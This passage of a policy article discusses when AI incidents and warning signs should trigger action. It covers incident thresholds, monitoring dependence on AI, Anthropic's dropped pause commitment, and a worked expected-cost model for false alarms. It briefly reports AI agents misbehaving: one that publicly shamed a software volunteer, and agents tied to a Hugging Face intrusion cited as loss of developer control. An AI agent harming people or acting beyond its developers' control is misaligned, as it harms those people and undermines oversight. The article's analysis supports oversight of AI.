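| Alert | Near miss, or relevance to other countries without severe harm | 2 | The agent that publicly shamed a software volunteer |
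| Discard | AI not a cause, case out of scope, or no condition met | 3 | An alleged ricin plot in which nobody confirmed AI's role |

The sample is small, and the researchers concede that other assessors might judge some cases differently. Even an immediate trigger can't prompt action until someone detects the problem. The trigger for loss of developer control would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI didn't link the intrusion to its agents until nine days after it began.

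The thresholds can also miss harm that builds up from many small events. Under SB 53, harm is catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. European rules on computer failures in finance instead require firms to combine incidents with the same root cause, and set much lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

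Dependence on AI may never produce an incident. Gomez and colleagues recommend monitoring harms that are always present the way banks monitor fraud. A bank expects some fraud and acts when losses exceed a set tolerance. This approach would suit most measures of dependence and review, provided that the baseline stays fixed. Suppose a utility has 100 engineers who can run its network by hand and loses 8% of them each year. A rule that triggers on a 20% fall from the previous year would never trigger, even after ten years, when 43 engineers remained. If the rule measured the fall from the original 100, it would trigger in the third year.

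### Anthropic's revised pause commitment

Setting a threshold in advance saves time. It also makes agreement easier, because nobody yet knows whom the threshold will hurt. Outsiders can then tell when someone ignores it. But a company can drop a threshold it set for itself whenever it wants.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. In place of the commitment, the company publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports.

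Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It also said that testing often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that government action had been slow. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME that he welcomed the emphasis on transparency but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

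Anthropic's argument is reasonable if only one company would pause, since rivals might well catch up. But the new condition makes a pause least likely in a close race, when the pressure to neglect safety is greatest. Published risk reports only partly replace the old threshold, because METR later judged that the August report had understated how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

A threshold that bound all the leading companies would remove the objection that a company acting alone would fall behind its competitors. Companies may hesitate to agree on one privately, because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over their alleged coordination to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring. Setting the threshold by law would avoid that problem. A threshold could also trigger something less disruptive than a pause, such as an outside inspection, which a company could accept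 without falling far behind.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Suppose a regulator monitors an AI system that runs a power network. Missing a real warning would cost $20 billion, and the danger is real in one quarter out of 100. The indicator detects 90% of real dangers but also gives a false alarm in 10% of safe quarters. Over 25 years it would sound about 11 times, and about ten of the alarms would be false. When it sounds, the chance that the danger is real is

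(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 8%

The regulator can compare its options by adding the cost of each response to the loss it would still expect.

expected cost = cost of response + p × loss × (1 − share of loss avoided)

Here p is the chance that the danger is real. The costs in the table are invented, in millions of dollars.

| Response | Cost of response | Loss avoided | Expected cost, p = 1% | p = 8% | p = 50% |
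|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | 200 | 1,600 | 10,000 |
| Inspect urgently | 10 | 30% | 150 | 1,130 | 7,010 |
| Halt new uses of the AI | 300 | 60% | 380 | 940 | 4,300 |
| Withdraw the AI | 3,000 | 95% | 3,010 | 3,080 | 3,500 |

If the regulator could only withdraw the AI or do nothing, it should do nothing unless p, the chance that the alarm was real, exceeded about 16%. It would therefore be right to ignore an alarm with a p of 8%. If it could also use the intermediate responses, it would halt new uses, which would cut the expected cost from $1.6 billion to $940 million. It could also inspect before deciding, since an inspection might show whether the danger was real. A false alarm would then cost $10 million instead of $3 billion, and staff would be less likely to start ignoring alarms.

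The calculation becomes unhelpful when the possible loss is extreme. For a loss of $550 trillion, the top of Stix and colleagues' scale, withdrawing the AI would be worthwhile even if the chance that the danger was real were only about one in 174,000. No indicator could distinguish that chance from zero, so the formula would justify withdrawal after almost any reading. Regulators would do better to decide beforehand which cheap, reversible steps to take after a weak warning, and to require stronger evidence for costly ones.

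Somebody also has to be responsible for taking those steps. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, argues that institutions often discount evidence because acting before danger is certain seems costly or alarmist. She proposes a council of AI companies and security officials that would meet weekly to assess incidents and near misses. It would send its assessment to one senior White House official with the authority to order tests or convene an emergency response. The companies would still supply much of the evidence, so the council would also need evidence from independent sources.

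### Which measures must start now

Some baselines will be impossible to reconstruct. The Polish colonoscopy centres could measure a decline because they knew how many growths their doctors had found before the AI arrived. A hospital that starts recording only after all its doctors have used AI for years won't know how much skill they have lost, and may find no comparable doctors who never used it. Similarly, a utility that starts recording late won't know how quickly it used to restore service by hand or how many people could do it. Gomez and colleagues say there are still too few recorded AI incidents to establish reliable baselines, so incident data will need to be collected over a sustained period.

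Critics of early measurement can argue that poor indicators give false comfort. Officials may report the figures that are easiest to collect, find them stable and conclude that nothing is wrong. Companies also have a reason to defend a poor definition once it is in use. Definitions already differ. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of possible mental health emergencies, while Sharma and colleagues measured Claude conversations that could distort users' beliefs or values. These measures overlap but cannot be combined into one rate. Gomez and colleagues warn that thresholds written before the definitions and data exist may look complete but be impossible to apply.

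Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, favour adopting imperfect working definitions now, then testing and refining them. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers a starting point, with 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws.

The danger of false comfort comes mostly from how officials rate a measurement. A regulator can collect raw records now, such as the date of each engineer's last manual shift and the time each fallback test took, without declaring any level safe. If it later finds that its definition of a qualified engineer was too loose, it can recalculate every earlier figure from those records, which it couldn't do from yearly ratings of green, amber or red alone.
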